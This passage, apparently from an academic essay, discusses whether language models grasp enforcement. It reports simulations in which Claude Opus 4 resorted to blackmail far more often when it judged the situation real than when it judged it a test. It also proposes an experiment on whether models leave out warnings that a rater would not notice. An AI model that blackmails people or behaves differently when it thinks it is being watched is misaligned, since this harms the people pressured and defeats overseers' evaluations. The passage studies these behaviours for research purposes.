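None of this implies that models can't represent norms or sanctions. A model that complies only when it would get caught has to estimate whether anyone will notice, which requires some grasp of enforcement. In one set of simulations that Baum and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. This suggests that the model is sensitive to oversight, which makes a general inability to represent enforcement less plausible.

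Their argument also suggests how tuning could cause omissions. A rater can see an unfair accusation but may not notice that the visa is missing, so training would penalise unfair accusations more reliably than omissions. An experimenter could test whether a model has learned this difference by adding a sentence to the care worker's message. In one version, she says that an immigration solicitor will check the answer, and in the other, that her sister will. Mentioning the solicitor could also prompt the model to discuss visas, so the test needs a second pair of stories in which her visa lets her change employers freely. If the model warns her about the visa more often when a solicitor will check the answer, but only in the stories where the visa ties her to her employer, it was able to represent that dependency all along.
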